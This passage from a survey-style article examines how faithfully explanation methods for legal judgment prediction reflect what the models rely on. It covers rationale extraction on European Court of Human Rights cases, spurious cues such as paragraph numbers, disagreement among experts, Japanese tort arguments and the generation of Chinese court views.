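Part of the mismatch comes from the quota. In *Knežević v. Croatia* the lawyer marked 10 of 15 paragraphs, but the model, trained to keep about 30 per cent, selected five. Other mismatches are more serious because the model overlooks key paragraphs. In *Kaimova and Others v. Russia*, which concerned a prisoner who died after contracting tuberculosis, it missed those describing how staff ignored his condition. It chose one that said he had told the prison about his illness and received standard treatment. It still correctly predicted a complaint about the right to life.

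The lawyer found this pattern more widely. The models treated mentions of illness or medical examinations as signs of ill-treatment, even where nothing suggested it. They also tended to select paragraphs that mentioned appeals. In *Brajović and Others v. Montenegro*, the applicants had appealed over their legal costs and the appeal court never ruled. The model seemed to respond to any mention of a higher court rather than connect the original judgment with the appeal court's failure to rule. Chalkidis and colleagues suspect it had learned a crude rule that if the applicant appealed, the trial was unfair.

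These selections are poor legal reasons, but they may be fairly faithful to how the model made its predictions. If mentions of tuberculosis influenced those predictions, a selection that matched the lawyer's would have hidden this flaw.

### Removing the cues

Two of the cues that models pick up, a standard opening sentence and low paragraph numbers, have nothing to do with the events in the case. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examined an older dataset for predicting whether the court found any violation. The court had declared about 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases inadmissible, often for procedural reasons such as a missed deadline, and the dataset labelled these "no violation". Almost all of them began with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. The paragraphs describing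 their facts also had lower numbers, because in admissible cases a separate section on procedure comes before the facts.

The models relied on both differences. A model trained with paragraph numbers had an F1 of about 81, which fell to 51 when T.Y.S.S and colleagues removed the numbers from the test cases. Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation flipped the prediction.

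To find such cues, they trained simple decision trees to predict outcomes from words and collected the words that the trees used. An expert on the court then sorted these into legally relevant and irrelevant ones. Removing the irrelevant words from the text would not be enough, since a model can also infer the accused state or the length of the file. T.Y.S.S and colleagues instead trained the model to forget them:

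$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_c}\Big[L\big(C(F(x)), y_c\big) - \sum_k \lambda_k L\big(D_k(F(x)), y_k\big)\Big]$$

Here $F$ turns the text into a vector, and $C$ predicts the outcome $y_c$ from it. Each $D_k$ is an adversary that predicts a cue $y_k$, such as the accused state, from the same vector. Training rewards each $D_k$ for predicting its cue accurately and rewards $F$ when those predictions are wrong.

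These models make no selection of their own. T.Y.S.S and colleagues scored each word afterwards by how strongly the output responded to it, and combined the scores by paragraph. They then measured the match with an expert's paragraphs, in per cent:

| Task | Random | Original model | Without paragraph numbers | Also without the other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 28.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
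| Articles invoked | 36.7 | 39.1 | 41.5 | 44.8 |
| Articles violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 46.0 |

The original models barely beat chance at selecting paragraphs. Removing the cues improved their selections on every task, though each figure has a standard error of about three points. Prediction accuracy hardly changed, with F1 on the first task going from 81.2 to 81.5, so an accuracy test would not have revealed which model relied on the court's paragraph numbering.

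The answer key for the last two rows comes from the earlier study, in which the lawyer marked the paragraphs that showed signs of a complaint in 50 cases. T.Y.S.S and colleagues assume that these paragraphs also matter to whether the court finds a violation. For M., that assumption would blur the difference between paragraphs 3 and 6.

### Two lawyers and 76 sets of markings

All of these scores treat one lawyer's selection as correct. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two specialists in human rights law to mark the same 40 cases. For each article the applicant had invoked, they predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. This gave 76 case-article pairs.

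Xu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of words on which the two specialists agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by accident. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The average was 0.24, and no pair exceeded 0.56.

Much of the disagreement came from how the task described the complaint. Article 6, on fair trials, has many parts, and the specialists weren't told which part the applicant meant. Their kappa was 0.15 on Article 6 and 0.26 on the other articles. It was only 0.09 on complaints missing from the court's online database, which tends to list only the main complaint. Xu and colleagues added the missing complaints by hand after finding gaps in about a quarter of their cases. Any dataset that takes its labels straight from the database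 may have the same gaps. Agreement also fell as the number of fact paragraphs rose.

Xu and colleagues report the surprising result that the specialists' markings agreed more when their predicted outcomes differed. But the paper's coding rule assigns 1 to pairs with the same prediction, and those pairs have the higher kappa, 0.34 against 0.23. Either the rule or the interpretation must be wrong. Two lawyers could still mark the same passage and draw opposite conclusions from it, and their markings wouldn't show which conclusion each drew. For example, one might read the governor's remark about drugs in M.'s case as a good reason to open letters, and another as proof that the prison had only a general worry.

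The models did worse than the second lawyer, with a kappa of 0.09 to 0.12 against either specialist. Giving them the text of the relevant article raised their F1 from about 66 to 74 but left the kappa almost unchanged. A low score against one lawyer is weak evidence that a model's passages are legally wrong, but these models agreed poorly with both. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), which uses newer Strasbourg data, also reports that extracted rationales diverge sharply from lawyers' reasons.

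### Arguments that the court accepted

A Japanese dataset records how the court treated each argument, instead of asking lawyers which passages matter. For *Japanese Tort-case Dataset for Rationale-supported Legal Judgment Prediction* (Yamada, Tokunaga and colleagues, 2023), 41 people with legal training annotated 3,477 judgments, mostly about defamation and privacy. These contain 7,978 separate decisions, because one judgment can decide several alleged wrongs. The annotators extracted the undisputed facts and 59,697 arguments by the parties, and recorded whether the court accepted each argument. The model receives the facts and arguments, and predicts both the outcome and which arguments the court accepted.

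This input resembles a live dispute more than a finished statement of facts does. In M.'s case, the guard's claim about a suspicious stain and M.'s reply that it was coffee would be two arguments, and the model would have to predict which one the court believed. However, the judges wrote the documents that the arguments come from.

The best models correctly predicted whether the court would accept an argument 67.4 per cent of the time, and predicted 68.3 per cent of outcomes correctly. Always answering "no tort" would have been right for 53 per cent of outcomes. When Yamada and colleagues supplied the true list of accepted arguments, accuracy on outcomes rose to 88 per cent. A simple classifier did equally well using only the proportion of each side's arguments that had succeeded, without their content. The hard part is therefore predicting which arguments the court will accept.

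Yamada and colleagues compared two ways of connecting the arguments to the outcome. The best models predict both together from shared vectors, so the outcome need not depend on the arguments they list as accepted. In the second design, one model picks the arguments it expects the court to accept, and another predicts the outcome from those alone. This links the prediction much more tightly to the explanation, and the best version's accuracy was 67.3 per cent, only one point below that of the best joint models.

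Some cases may be impossible to predict from such input. Four legal experts reviewed 60 decisions that all the main models had got wrong. They could not predict the outcome at all in 23, and felt confident about their prediction in only four. In 35, essential information was missing, often because the judgment referred to evidence in another document.

COLIEE, an annual competition in legal text processing, adopted the task in 2025. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* (2025), a report by one of the teams, gives the best results as 76.5 per cent accuracy on outcomes and an F1 of 71.2 on accepted arguments. On the next year's test cases the best results were 72.7 and 68.2, according to *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026). The second measure may be easy to satisfy. Courts accepted about 51 per cent of the arguments in the training data. If the organisers compute F1 for accepted arguments, a program that accepted every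 argument would have a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 1, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.51 \times 1}{0.51 + 1} \approx 0.68$$

That is about as good as the 2026 winner.

The NOWJ team's method is further evidence of the same weakness. In 2026, whenever its model accepted at least one and a half times as many of a party's arguments as it rejected, the team marked them all as accepted. It marked them all as rejected when the model had mostly rejected them. This raised F1 from 63.4 to 64.8, although the explanation no longer distinguished a party's good arguments from its bad ones.

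The same system predicts outcomes by identifying which arguments conflict, letting the more probable one defeat the other, and counting the survivors on each side. The team presents this as traceable reasoning. But in the runs it submitted, the list of accepted arguments came from the underlying neural network, not from the count that decided the outcome, so the list could differ from the set of arguments that produced the prediction.

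## Highlighted words put before legal experts

Chalkidis and colleagues had to train their model to select paragraphs, but other methods take a model that is already trained and work out which words affected its prediction. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) applied two such methods to European Court of Human Rights cases and asked a lawyer whether the marked words made sense as reasons for the outcome.

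### Wrongly labelled cases

The predictor needed reliable examples of cases with and without a violation. The dataset that Chalkidis and two co-authors published in 2019 labels 5,263 cases as non-violations, but Namazov and colleagues found that only 1,143 of those labels are correct. Most of the mislabeled cases are the inadmissible ones that T.Y.S.S and colleagues had noticed, in which the court never decided whether anyone had breached the Convention. In some of the rest, the court found a violation, but the keyword search that produced the labels missed it.

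Namazov and colleagues also criticise the 2021 dataset used in the paragraph-selection experiments, but by their own figures the problem is much smaller there. Of the dataset's 1,045 reported non-violations, 1,005 are correct.

They therefore built a new dataset from the court's online database, with 15,221 violation cases and 1,573 non-violation cases. They left out cases in which the court found the same article both violated and not violated. For the experiments, they used all the non-violations and an equal number of violations. Their predictor, a small language model trained on legal texts, reached an F1 of 77 out of 100.

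### Choosing the words

Several methods score how much each word matters to a prediction. Attention scores are the weights the network uses to combine information from different words. Gradient scores estimate how much the output would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. LIME hides random sets of words, records the new predictions and fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight.

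No technique is best for every text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, therefore proposed choosing a technique separately for each text, a method that Namazov and colleagues call ISR. Their legal version works as follows:

1. Score every token with each of seven techniques, one of which assigns scores at random.
2. For each technique and each permitted length, collect the high-scoring runs of consecutive tokens. A run has at least five tokens and at most 2.5 per cent of the text.
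3. Hide each collection in turn and measure how far the predictor's output moves.
4. Keep the collection whose removal moves the output most.

The original method returns a single rationale, which can be one word. Namazov and colleagues changed this because a legal decision can rarely rest on one short passage.

The other method, MaRC, searches for the best selection directly. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, give each word a mask value $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1. The masked text $\tilde{x}$ mixes the original text $x$ with meaningless filler $b$, and its complement $\tilde{x}^c$ does the reverse:

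$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)b \qquad \tilde{x}^c = (1-\lambda)x + \lambda b$$

A word with a mask value near 1 stays in $\tilde{x}$ and disappears from $\tilde{x}^c$. MaRC then adjusts the mask, without changing the predictor, to minimise

$$-\log p(c \mid \tilde{x}) + \log p(c \mid \tilde{x}^c) + \Omega_\lambda + \Omega_\sigma$$

where $c$ is the label to explain. The first term rewards a selection from which the predictor is confident of that label, and the second rewards leftovers from which it is not. $\Omega_\lambda$ penalises long selections. The last term, $\Omega_\sigma$, encourages neighbouring words to have similar mask values, so that the result consists of phrases and not isolated words.

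Finding one mask takes hundreds of runs of the predictor, or two to three minutes for a small language model. Of the methods Brinner and Zarrieß tested on film reviews, MaRC selected text that best matched the passages people had marked. According to Namazov and colleagues, Brinner and Zarrieß used the correct label as $c$. Namazov and colleagues used the predicted label instead, because the correct label is not known when a program is in real use.

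### Scores relative to a blank document

Raw sufficiency and comprehensiveness are hard to compare between predictors. If a predictor is 90 per cent confident of a violation after reading the facts and 85 per cent confident after reading nothing, no selection can make much difference. The normalised versions divide by the confidence that the text adds. Leaving aside a rule for cases in which hiding words raises confidence, they come to

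$$\text{NormSuff} = \frac{p(R)-p(\varnothing)}{p(D)-p(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{NormComp} = \frac{p(D)-p(D\setminus R)}{p(D)-p(\varnothing)}$$

where $p$ is the confidence in the predicted label given the whole text $D$, the marked words $R$, the text without them $D\setminus R$, or a blank document $\varnothing$. Higher is better on both, whereas a good selection has low raw sufficiency.

Suppose M.'s predictor gives "violation" a probability of 0.90 from the full text, 0.50 from a blank document, 0.70 from the marked words and 0.60 from the rest. Normalised sufficiency is then 0.20/0.40 = 0.50, and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

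The table gives the main results of Namazov and colleagues. Scaled attention multiplies each attention score by its gradient. The last two columns report F1, which is based on correct labels rather than confidence. A good selection has a high F1 in the first of these columns and a low F1 in the second.

| Words chosen by | NormSuff | NormComp | F1 from marked words | F1 without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
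| Chance | 0.25 | 0.45 | 51 | 54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 56 | 41 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 73 | 44 |
| Scaled attention | 0.31 | 0.53 | 57 | 54 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 60 | 52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 58 | 44 |

MaRC has by far the best normalised scores, but it selects words by maximising almost the same quantities. ISR's good comprehensiveness is also unsurprising, because it selects the words whose removal changes the output most. Its sufficiency is barely better than chance. These scores show that the searches succeeded, but they are weaker evidence that the methods found what the predictor relies on in an ordinary case. The methods also marked different amounts of text, which affects both measures.

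### Why the measures disagree

Attention finds the most useful words as measured by F1. The predictor scores 73 from those words alone, close to its 77 on the full text, yet their normalised sufficiency is about the same as that of random words. The two results are compatible because F1 depends only on which label has the highest probability, while sufficiency also reflects changes in the predictor's confidence. If its confidence in "violation" falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the label stays the same, so F1 doesn't register the drop.

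A low F1 after removal is also ambiguous. If removing words made the predictor give every text the same label, its F1 on this balanced test set would be about 33, whichever words were removed.

All four measures require the predictor to read texts with missing words, which it never saw in training. Removing random words eliminates 45 per cent of the confidence that the text adds, and some of that loss may come from the gaps themselves. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* how far this can distort the scores. They gave a film review classifier a detector for texts with missing words and changed its confidence only on those texts. The comprehensiveness of its attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although its predictions and explanations for complete reviews stayed the same. With the detector in place, even randomly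 chosen words scored 0.65.

MaRC contains no such trick, but it searches thousands of possible masks for one that produces the right confidence. Brinner and Zarrieß acknowledge that networks behave unpredictably on unnatural inputs, and they smooth the mask and add noise to limit this. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness still have some value as measures. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) cites a comparison in which they picked out faithful rationales better than other measures did.

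*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed removing the marked features from the training and test data, then training a new model from scratch. The new model is trained on data with gaps, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. The paper's image classifier was 76.7 per cent accurate on intact pictures. When a random 90 per cent of each picture was deleted, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent without retraining but only to 63.5 per cent with it. Most of the fall without retraining therefore happened because the altered pictures were unlike the training data.

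This test reversed the ranking on the Strasbourg cases. ISR did better than MaRC, and plain attention did best. Namazov and colleagues suggest that MaRC and ISR depend on whole phrases more than on single important words. The test removes a fixed percentage of tokens from every text, so when a method marks phrases, some of the removed tokens are words such as "and the".

Retraining can also mislead when a case file contains the same information in different words. If every mention of "Dr" were removed from the facts about M., a new model could learn from "the specialist who treated him" instead, and its accuracy might not fall. The test would then suggest that "Dr" had been unimportant to the original predictor. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) notes that the test cannot distinguish an unfaithful explanation from redundant data, and that retraining makes it impossible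 to draw conclusions about the deployed model. Hooker and colleagues accept that the two models differ, but argue that a sharp fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed features mattered, while accuracy can hold steady for several reasons.

### "Just random words"

For the human evaluation, Namazov and colleagues used ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five under Article 6 (fair trial) and five under Article 8. One legal expert read the facts and marked the passages that supported the outcome. A second expert saw only the passages marked by the first expert, by MaRC or by ISR, and decided whether each set supported a finding of violation and whether it was enough to justify that finding.

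MaRC's selections failed on both counts in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's in nine. Many were unreadable, such as "stated that, based" and "000.8. on 28". In *Malayevy v. Russia*, which involved an eviction from a flat in Moscow, ISR marked 25 fragments, such as "the neighbours . 11 . on 5", which the grader called "just random words".

The highlights may not be entirely random. Fourteen of the 25 contain a paragraph number with a few words on either side. Predictors trained on the 2019 dataset relied on such numbers, which identified the inadmissible cases. The new dataset has no inadmissible cases, so the numbers should be less informative here, and the scoring techniques may just favour numbers and punctuation. Removing the numbers and retraining the predictor would help settle this.

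The selector marked whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them, which kept the order of events clear. It marked 91 passages totalling 3,959 tokens, while MaRC marked 168 totalling 5,183. *Vassallo v. Hungary* concerned a father who wanted his children returned to Spain. The selector's passages describe the couple's life there, the mother's decision to stay in Hungary with the children, and the court orders for their return. MaRC kept one readable sentence about the authorities' alleged failure to act swiftly, but reduced the family's separation to "ibiza alone . b . went to hungary". Namazov and colleagues describe the selector's passages as far more sufficient than the automatic ones, but do not report how many of the selector's ten sets passed.

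The comparison favoured the selector, who knew that the court had found a violation and could look for passages that led to that finding. The two methods had to explain whatever the predictor had output, and the paper does not report whether the predictor was right in all ten cases. If it had predicted "no violation" in one of them, even a perfect explanation of that prediction would probably have failed the grader's test.

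Ten cases are also too few for precise conclusions. If they were a random sample, seven failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent, and the gap between MaRC and ISR could be due to chance. Relying on a single grader is another weakness, since the two specialists in the study by Xu and colleagues agreed poorly on which words mattered. However, an earlier round of this project also gave poor results. Several experts judged individual fragments from five other cases and decided by majority vote that only 13 of MaRC's 159 fragments, and 8 of ISR's 170, supported a violation.

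Expert time was the main obstacle to a larger study, so Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the grader. Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2, open models from 2023 and 2024, judged the same 30 sets of passages. The best agreement with the grader was Llama's kappa of 0.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71) on whether the passages were enough. Gemma's kappa was as low as −0.23 on whether the passages supported the outcome.

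When their prompts included tidied-up versions of the expert grader's comments on other cases, Mixtral and Gemma reached a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency, but only about 0.2 with the grader. All three did judge the fragments from *Malayevy* useless. Current models might agree with the grader much more, but the 30 sets would still be too few to measure that agreement precisely.

### Is the method or the predictor at fault?

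The grader judged plausibility, so some of the rejected fragments may still have been faithful. If the title "Dr" produced the prediction for M., MaRC would be right to mark "to Dr K., the", and the flaw would be in the predictor. Brinner and Zarrieß warn that if a network does not reason as people do, its rationales "will be incomprehensible to humans".

Some of the problems clearly come from the method. ISR can mark as few as five tokens and stop mid-sentence, and the grader saw the fragments without the surrounding text. Highlighting them in the full judgment would have made them easier to follow, but a reader might then have supplied a reason that the marked words did not contain.

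One way to separate the two causes is to keep the explanation method and change the predictor. T.Y.S.S and colleagues trained a predictor to ignore misleading cues, and its highest-scoring paragraphs then matched an expert's somewhat better, so at least part of the mismatch had come from the predictor.

Changing a predictor can also make its explanations worse. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tried to reduce bias in a model that predicts which articles an applicant invoked. During training, they pushed apart the model's representations of opposite words linked to stereotypes about warmth and competence. They explained the predictions with SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution by testing many combinations of words.

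Accuracy and the differences in predictions between demographic groups hardly changed. But the explanations became less sufficient. When the model was given only the top 10 per cent of tokens, the probability now shifted by 0.180 on average instead of 0.128. Pairing the same words at random had a similar effect, so the stereotypes were not the cause. El Kacemi and colleagues leave open whether the model's reasoning changed or only how SHAP distributed importance across the words. In either case, an auditor could not have used the change in explanation scores to judge the model's fairness.

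*Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* (Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh, 2024) scored whole paragraphs, so broken fragments cannot explain its results. One method added up gradient scores within each paragraph. The other hid a paragraph and measured how this affected the model's choice between two particular outcomes, such as "violated" and "claimed but not violated". The study then compared the scores with the paragraphs that the court cited. No correlation was stronger than 0.094, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

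In a custody case, the predictor correctly output that the applicant had claimed an unfair trial but the court had not found one. The second method's top-ranked paragraph described a court dismissing a father's request because he had not submitted the required documents. The court had cited this paragraph too, and it helps explain why the claim failed. But the next paragraph, about another person's refusal to cooperate with supervised visits, could support the opposite outcome. A lawyer may not be able to work out why the predictor chose one outcome over another, even from readable and relevant paragraphs.

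Staliūnaitė and colleagues also ran a test that used the predictor's internal vectors instead of highlighted words. They trained a simple classifier to detect a legal concept in the vectors, altered the vectors so that the classifier could no longer detect it, and checked whether the predictions got worse. The cases were annotated with 20 concepts relevant to fair trials. Erasing a concept left the F1 for violations unchanged or higher in 14 of the 20 tests. They conclude that the predictor does not depend on these concepts.

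That conclusion is plausible, but the test is weak. The accuracy figures move in steps of 1/32, which suggests a test set of 32 cases, so even a large effect could fail to reach statistical significance. For 11 of the 20 concepts, even before the erasure, the classifier identified none of the cases containing the concept, so there was little to erase. This suggests that the predictor had never represented those concepts in a form that a simple classifier could use.

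Deleting passages chosen by lawyers also avoids broken fragments. Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, asked legal experts to read 108 Swiss judgments in full and mark which parts of the facts supported the outcome, opposed it or were neutral. They then deleted one to four marked sentences at a time from the 74 cases in the test set. They counted the deleted text as supporting the prediction if the predictor's confidence fell, and as opposing it if the confidence rose. Finally, they compared these labels with the experts'.

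The F1 scores for supporting passages vary widely across the three languages, with French far the highest, but the share of deletions that contained supporting passages also differed. The last column of the table gives the approximate F1 score for choosing between "supports" and "opposes" by coin toss, calculated from those shares.

| Language | F1 for supporting passages, six models | Coin toss |
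|---|---|---|
| German | 15.1 to 27.0 | 16 |
| French | 40.2 to 48.5 | 44 |
| Italian | 11.2 to 19.7 | 4 |

The French models are therefore close to chance. The Italian models have the lowest scores but exceed chance by the largest ratio. No model scored above 4 on opposing passages in any language, but these passages were so rare that random selection would have scored no higher in German. The most accurate German predictor matched the experts less well on supporting passages than a less accurate one, scoring 22.0 against 27.0.

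A different experiment in the same study provides the clearest evidence against the predictors. Santosh and colleagues replaced the lower court's name with another court's and left the rest of the facts unchanged. The name is about seven words in a text of 350. Depending on the model and language, the swap changed up to 5 per cent of predictions from approval to dismissal, and up to 5 per cent the other way. The lower court's name is not a legal reason for allowing an appeal, though it could help a program predict the outcome because some lower courts may make more mistakes than others.

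## Writing the court's reasons for it: Chinese court views

A reader shown highlighted passages must still work out why they matter in law. A program can instead write out the reasons, and it can learn how from the millions of judgments that Chinese courts have published. A Chinese criminal judgment first sets out the facts the court found. A passage beginning "our court holds that", which researchers call the court view, then explains why those facts amount to a particular crime.

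Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Charge Predictions for Criminal Cases*, introduced the task of generating court views. In one of their examples, a man named Chen and eight or nine others stopped a motorcycle and beat its passenger, Lee, with steel pipes and a knife. A forensic examiner graded Lee's wound as minor. The court view says that Chen joined others in intentionally injuring a person with weapons, causing one minor injury, and that this was the crime of intentional injury. Ye and colleagues wanted programs to write court views to explain the output of charge predictors and to save drafting time in simple cases.

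### The charge as an input

Ye and colleagues' model takes the facts and the charge and writes the reasons that connect them. A judge or a separate prediction program supplies the charge. They include it because the facts often fit more than one charge. For example, a description of a killing may not mention a motive, but the reasons must include an intention to kill if the charge is intentional homicide, or carelessness if it is negligent homicide.

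The model consists of two neural networks. The first turns the words of the facts into vectors. The second writes the reasons one word at a time. At each step it works out which parts of the facts are most relevant to the next word, and combines them with what it has written so far and with a vector that stands for the charge. For facts $x$ and charge $v$, the probability of the reasons $y$ is

$$P(y \mid x, v) = \prod_{i} P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, v)$$

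so the charge influences the choice of every word.

The training data were 153,706 cases, each with one defendant and one charge. The reasons average about 31 words and the facts 220. Ye and colleagues replaced all names, numbers and dates with placeholders, so a wrong sum or date could not affect their scores. Three raters judged 100 of the model's texts and considered 72 per cent fit for use. The figure was 50 per cent for the best method that copied the reasons from a similar past case.

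### One minor injury, three false charges

Ye and colleagues then took a case of intentional injury and told the model that the charge was something else. The first row gives the court's own reasons, and the others give what the model wrote:

| Charge | Reasons |
|---|---|
| Intentional injury (true) | Intentionally injured another person's body, causing one person minor injury |
| Affray (false) | Beat others at will, causing one person minor injury, in vile circumstances |
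| Intentional homicide (false) | Intentionally and unlawfully deprived another of life, causing one person minor injury |
| Negligent homicide (false) | Negligently caused one person minor injury |

The injury is the same in every row because the model took it from the facts, but the attacker's state of mind changes with the charge. He acts with intent in the third row and carelessly in the fourth, although the model was given the same facts both times. A court has to find intent before it can convict someone of intentional homicide, whereas the model inferred the intent from the charge.

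Ye and colleagues suggest that users could treat a mismatch between the facts and the charge as a sign that the predicted charge is unreliable. That would work for the homicide text, because a victim can't be deprived of life and suffer only a minor injury. But if the victim had died, the model could have written a plausible justification for either kind of homicide, with no contradiction for the reader to notice.

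Another of their cases comes close to this. A driver who had carelessly run someone over was charged with negligent homicide. The full model wrote reasons for negligent homicide, but a version that did not receive the charge wrote reasons for a traffic offence. Both texts are plausible accounts of a fatal accident, and the charge determined which one the model wrote.

Generated reasons can therefore justify a charge without having helped produce it. Suppose a separate program predicts intentional homicide because the facts mention a knife. Ye's model receives only the charge from that program, so it would write the same text whatever had led to the prediction. The experiment covers only one case and doesn't show how often visible contradictions occur. But the model's design makes the reasons depend on the charge, so no larger sample is needed to establish that.

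### Fourteen words out of fifteen

Most work on court views scores a generated text by how many words it shares with the court's own. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. BLEU-4 calculates what share of the generated text's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occurs in the court's text. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and penalises texts that are too short.

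Here are two invented sentences:

- Court: "The defendant intentionally injured another person with a knife and caused one person minor injuries."
- Program: "The defendant negligently injured another person with a knife and caused one person minor injuries."

Fourteen of the fifteen words match, which gives a ROUGE-1 and a ROUGE-L of 93 out of 100. BLEU-4 is

$$\left(\tfrac{14}{15} \times \tfrac{12}{14} \times \tfrac{10}{13} \times \tfrac{9}{12}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.82$$

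or 82 out of 100, far above the 45.8 that Ye's model achieved on real cases. But the program's sentence describes no crime, because Chinese law does not punish negligence that causes only minor injuries. A correct paraphrase does much worse. "Using a knife, he deliberately wounded someone, whose injuries were minor" has a ROUGE-1 of about 31.

Court views are also full of set phrases. Reasons for a theft conviction usually begin by stating that the defendant intended to take illegal possession. When Ye and colleagues used the reasons from a random case with the same charge, without looking at the facts, they scored 53.6 on ROUGE-1, compared with 70.9 for their full model.

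They nevertheless defended these measures, because the scores of six methods rose with the human ratings. Calculated from their figures, the correlation between BLEU-4 and rated accuracy is 0.98, but much of that is due to an old translation system whose output was barely readable. Without it, the correlation across the other five methods is 0.70. A simple neural network had a lower BLEU-4 score (38.4) than both methods that copied from similar cases (40.1 and 42.8), although the raters found its texts more accurate and more often usable. Even a perfect correlation across methods would not mean that the score can detect a wrong charge in a single text.

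Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Lightweight Large Language Models for Court View Generation*, report a starker mismatch. Before training on court views, Gemma3-1B-IT had a ROUGE-1 of 29.4 on one dataset but named the right charge in only 5.7 per cent of cases. Qwen3-0.6B had a ROUGE-1 of 3.4 on the same dataset and named the right charge in 59.9 per cent. The difference is partly because Gemma often came close to the charge without using the correct legal term.

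### Keeping the text to the facts

Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2020) objected in *De-Biased Court's View Generation with Causality* that a court needs its reasons before it can reach a decision, so a program that must be told the outcome has little practical use. They studied civil disputes over private loans, in which the court view answers the plaintiff's claims. The court had accepted every claim in 76 per cent of their 66,904 cases. A model trained on such data tends to write that the plaintiff wins, whatever the facts.

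Wu and colleagues treat this imbalance as a confounder, a background factor that distorts the link between a case and its court view. The imbalance arises because people mostly sue when they expect to win. Let $I$ be the claims and facts, $V$ the court view, and $j$ the outcome. An ordinary model learns the first of these expressions, and the causal correction replaces it with the second:

$$P(V \mid I) = \sum_j P(V \mid I, j)\,P(j \mid I) \qquad P(V \mid do(I)) = \sum_j P(V \mid I, j)\,P(j)$$

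In practice, one text generator is trained only on cases in which the plaintiff won on every claim, and another only on the rest. Both generate a court view for each new case, and a separate predictor selects one. The predictor takes the case as input, so it still estimates $P(j \mid I)$. The improvement therefore probably comes more from the separate generators than from the causal formula.

In cases where the plaintiff had not won on every claim, raters gave the decision in the generated text 3.24 out of 5, compared with 1.78 for a standard network. ROUGE-1 rose only from 53.3 to 55.1. But the system writes a justification for each outcome and a predictor picks one, so the chosen text cannot explain the choice. The predictor also missed 27 per cent of the cases in which the court had rejected a claim, and in those cases the user would receive a court view explaining why the plaintiff should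 win.

*Event Grounded Criminal Court View Generation with Cooperative (Large) Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method meant to include the important events in court views for criminal cases. Three legal experts wrote 558 questions, about nine for each of 62 types of crime. For intentional injury, the questions cover the weapon, the injury, the cause of the fight, compensation, surrender, the victim's forgiveness and confession. One language model answers the questions from the facts, and a smaller one, BART, writes the court view from the facts and the answers. The type of crime determines the questions, so a wrong charge would still affect the text by directing attention to the wrong events.

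One of their cases shows what can go wrong both with and without this step. Qian cut Zhang with a kitchen knife during an argument, waited at the scene for the police and later paid compensation. The court convicted him of intentional injury.

- BART, working from the facts alone, wrote that Qian had intentionally injured another person's body and that this constituted intentional homicide. Its average ROUGE-1 across the test cases was 75.
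- BART, working from the answers alone, invented accomplices.
- The full system named the right crime. But in the paper's English translation, its text says that the victim heard someone had called the police and waited to be arrested. Yue and colleagues cite this passage as a strength, because it describes how the surrender happened.

The full system's average ROUGE-1 was 76.9, less than two points above BART given only the facts. Raters also found its texts more useful than those of a larger language model trained on the same task (4.09 against 3.76 out of 5), even though the larger model had a much higher average BLEU score (64.7 against 53.6).

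*Explaining legal judgments* (He, Tan and colleagues, 2023) made factual consistency a goal of training. Its model learns to write both the reasons and a chronological list of the events of the crime. Learning to produce the list should make the model attend to who did what, and when. On two datasets, it was 6.2 and 8.3 per cent more factually consistent than an earlier model that only sorts the facts into those that bear on guilt and those that bear on the sentence. This is progress on factual grounding, but not on faithfulness.

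### Reasons first, charge second

One way to make the reasons faithful is to base the prediction on them. *Towards Interactivity and Interpretability* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) does this with two models. The first reads the facts and writes one set of reasons for the charge and another for the sentence. The second uses the facts and these reasons to predict the charge and the prison term. In the paper's formula for the charge, the content of the prediction comes from the written reasons, and the facts only affect how much weight each word gets.

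Because the two models are separate, a judge can correct the reasons before they go to the second model. To simulate this, Wu and colleagues replaced the generated reasons with the court's own. The scores below are out of 100. Micro-F1 depends mostly on common charges, while macro-F1 counts each charge equally.

| Prediction | Generated reasons | Court's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Charge, micro-F1 | 95.2 | 99.2 |
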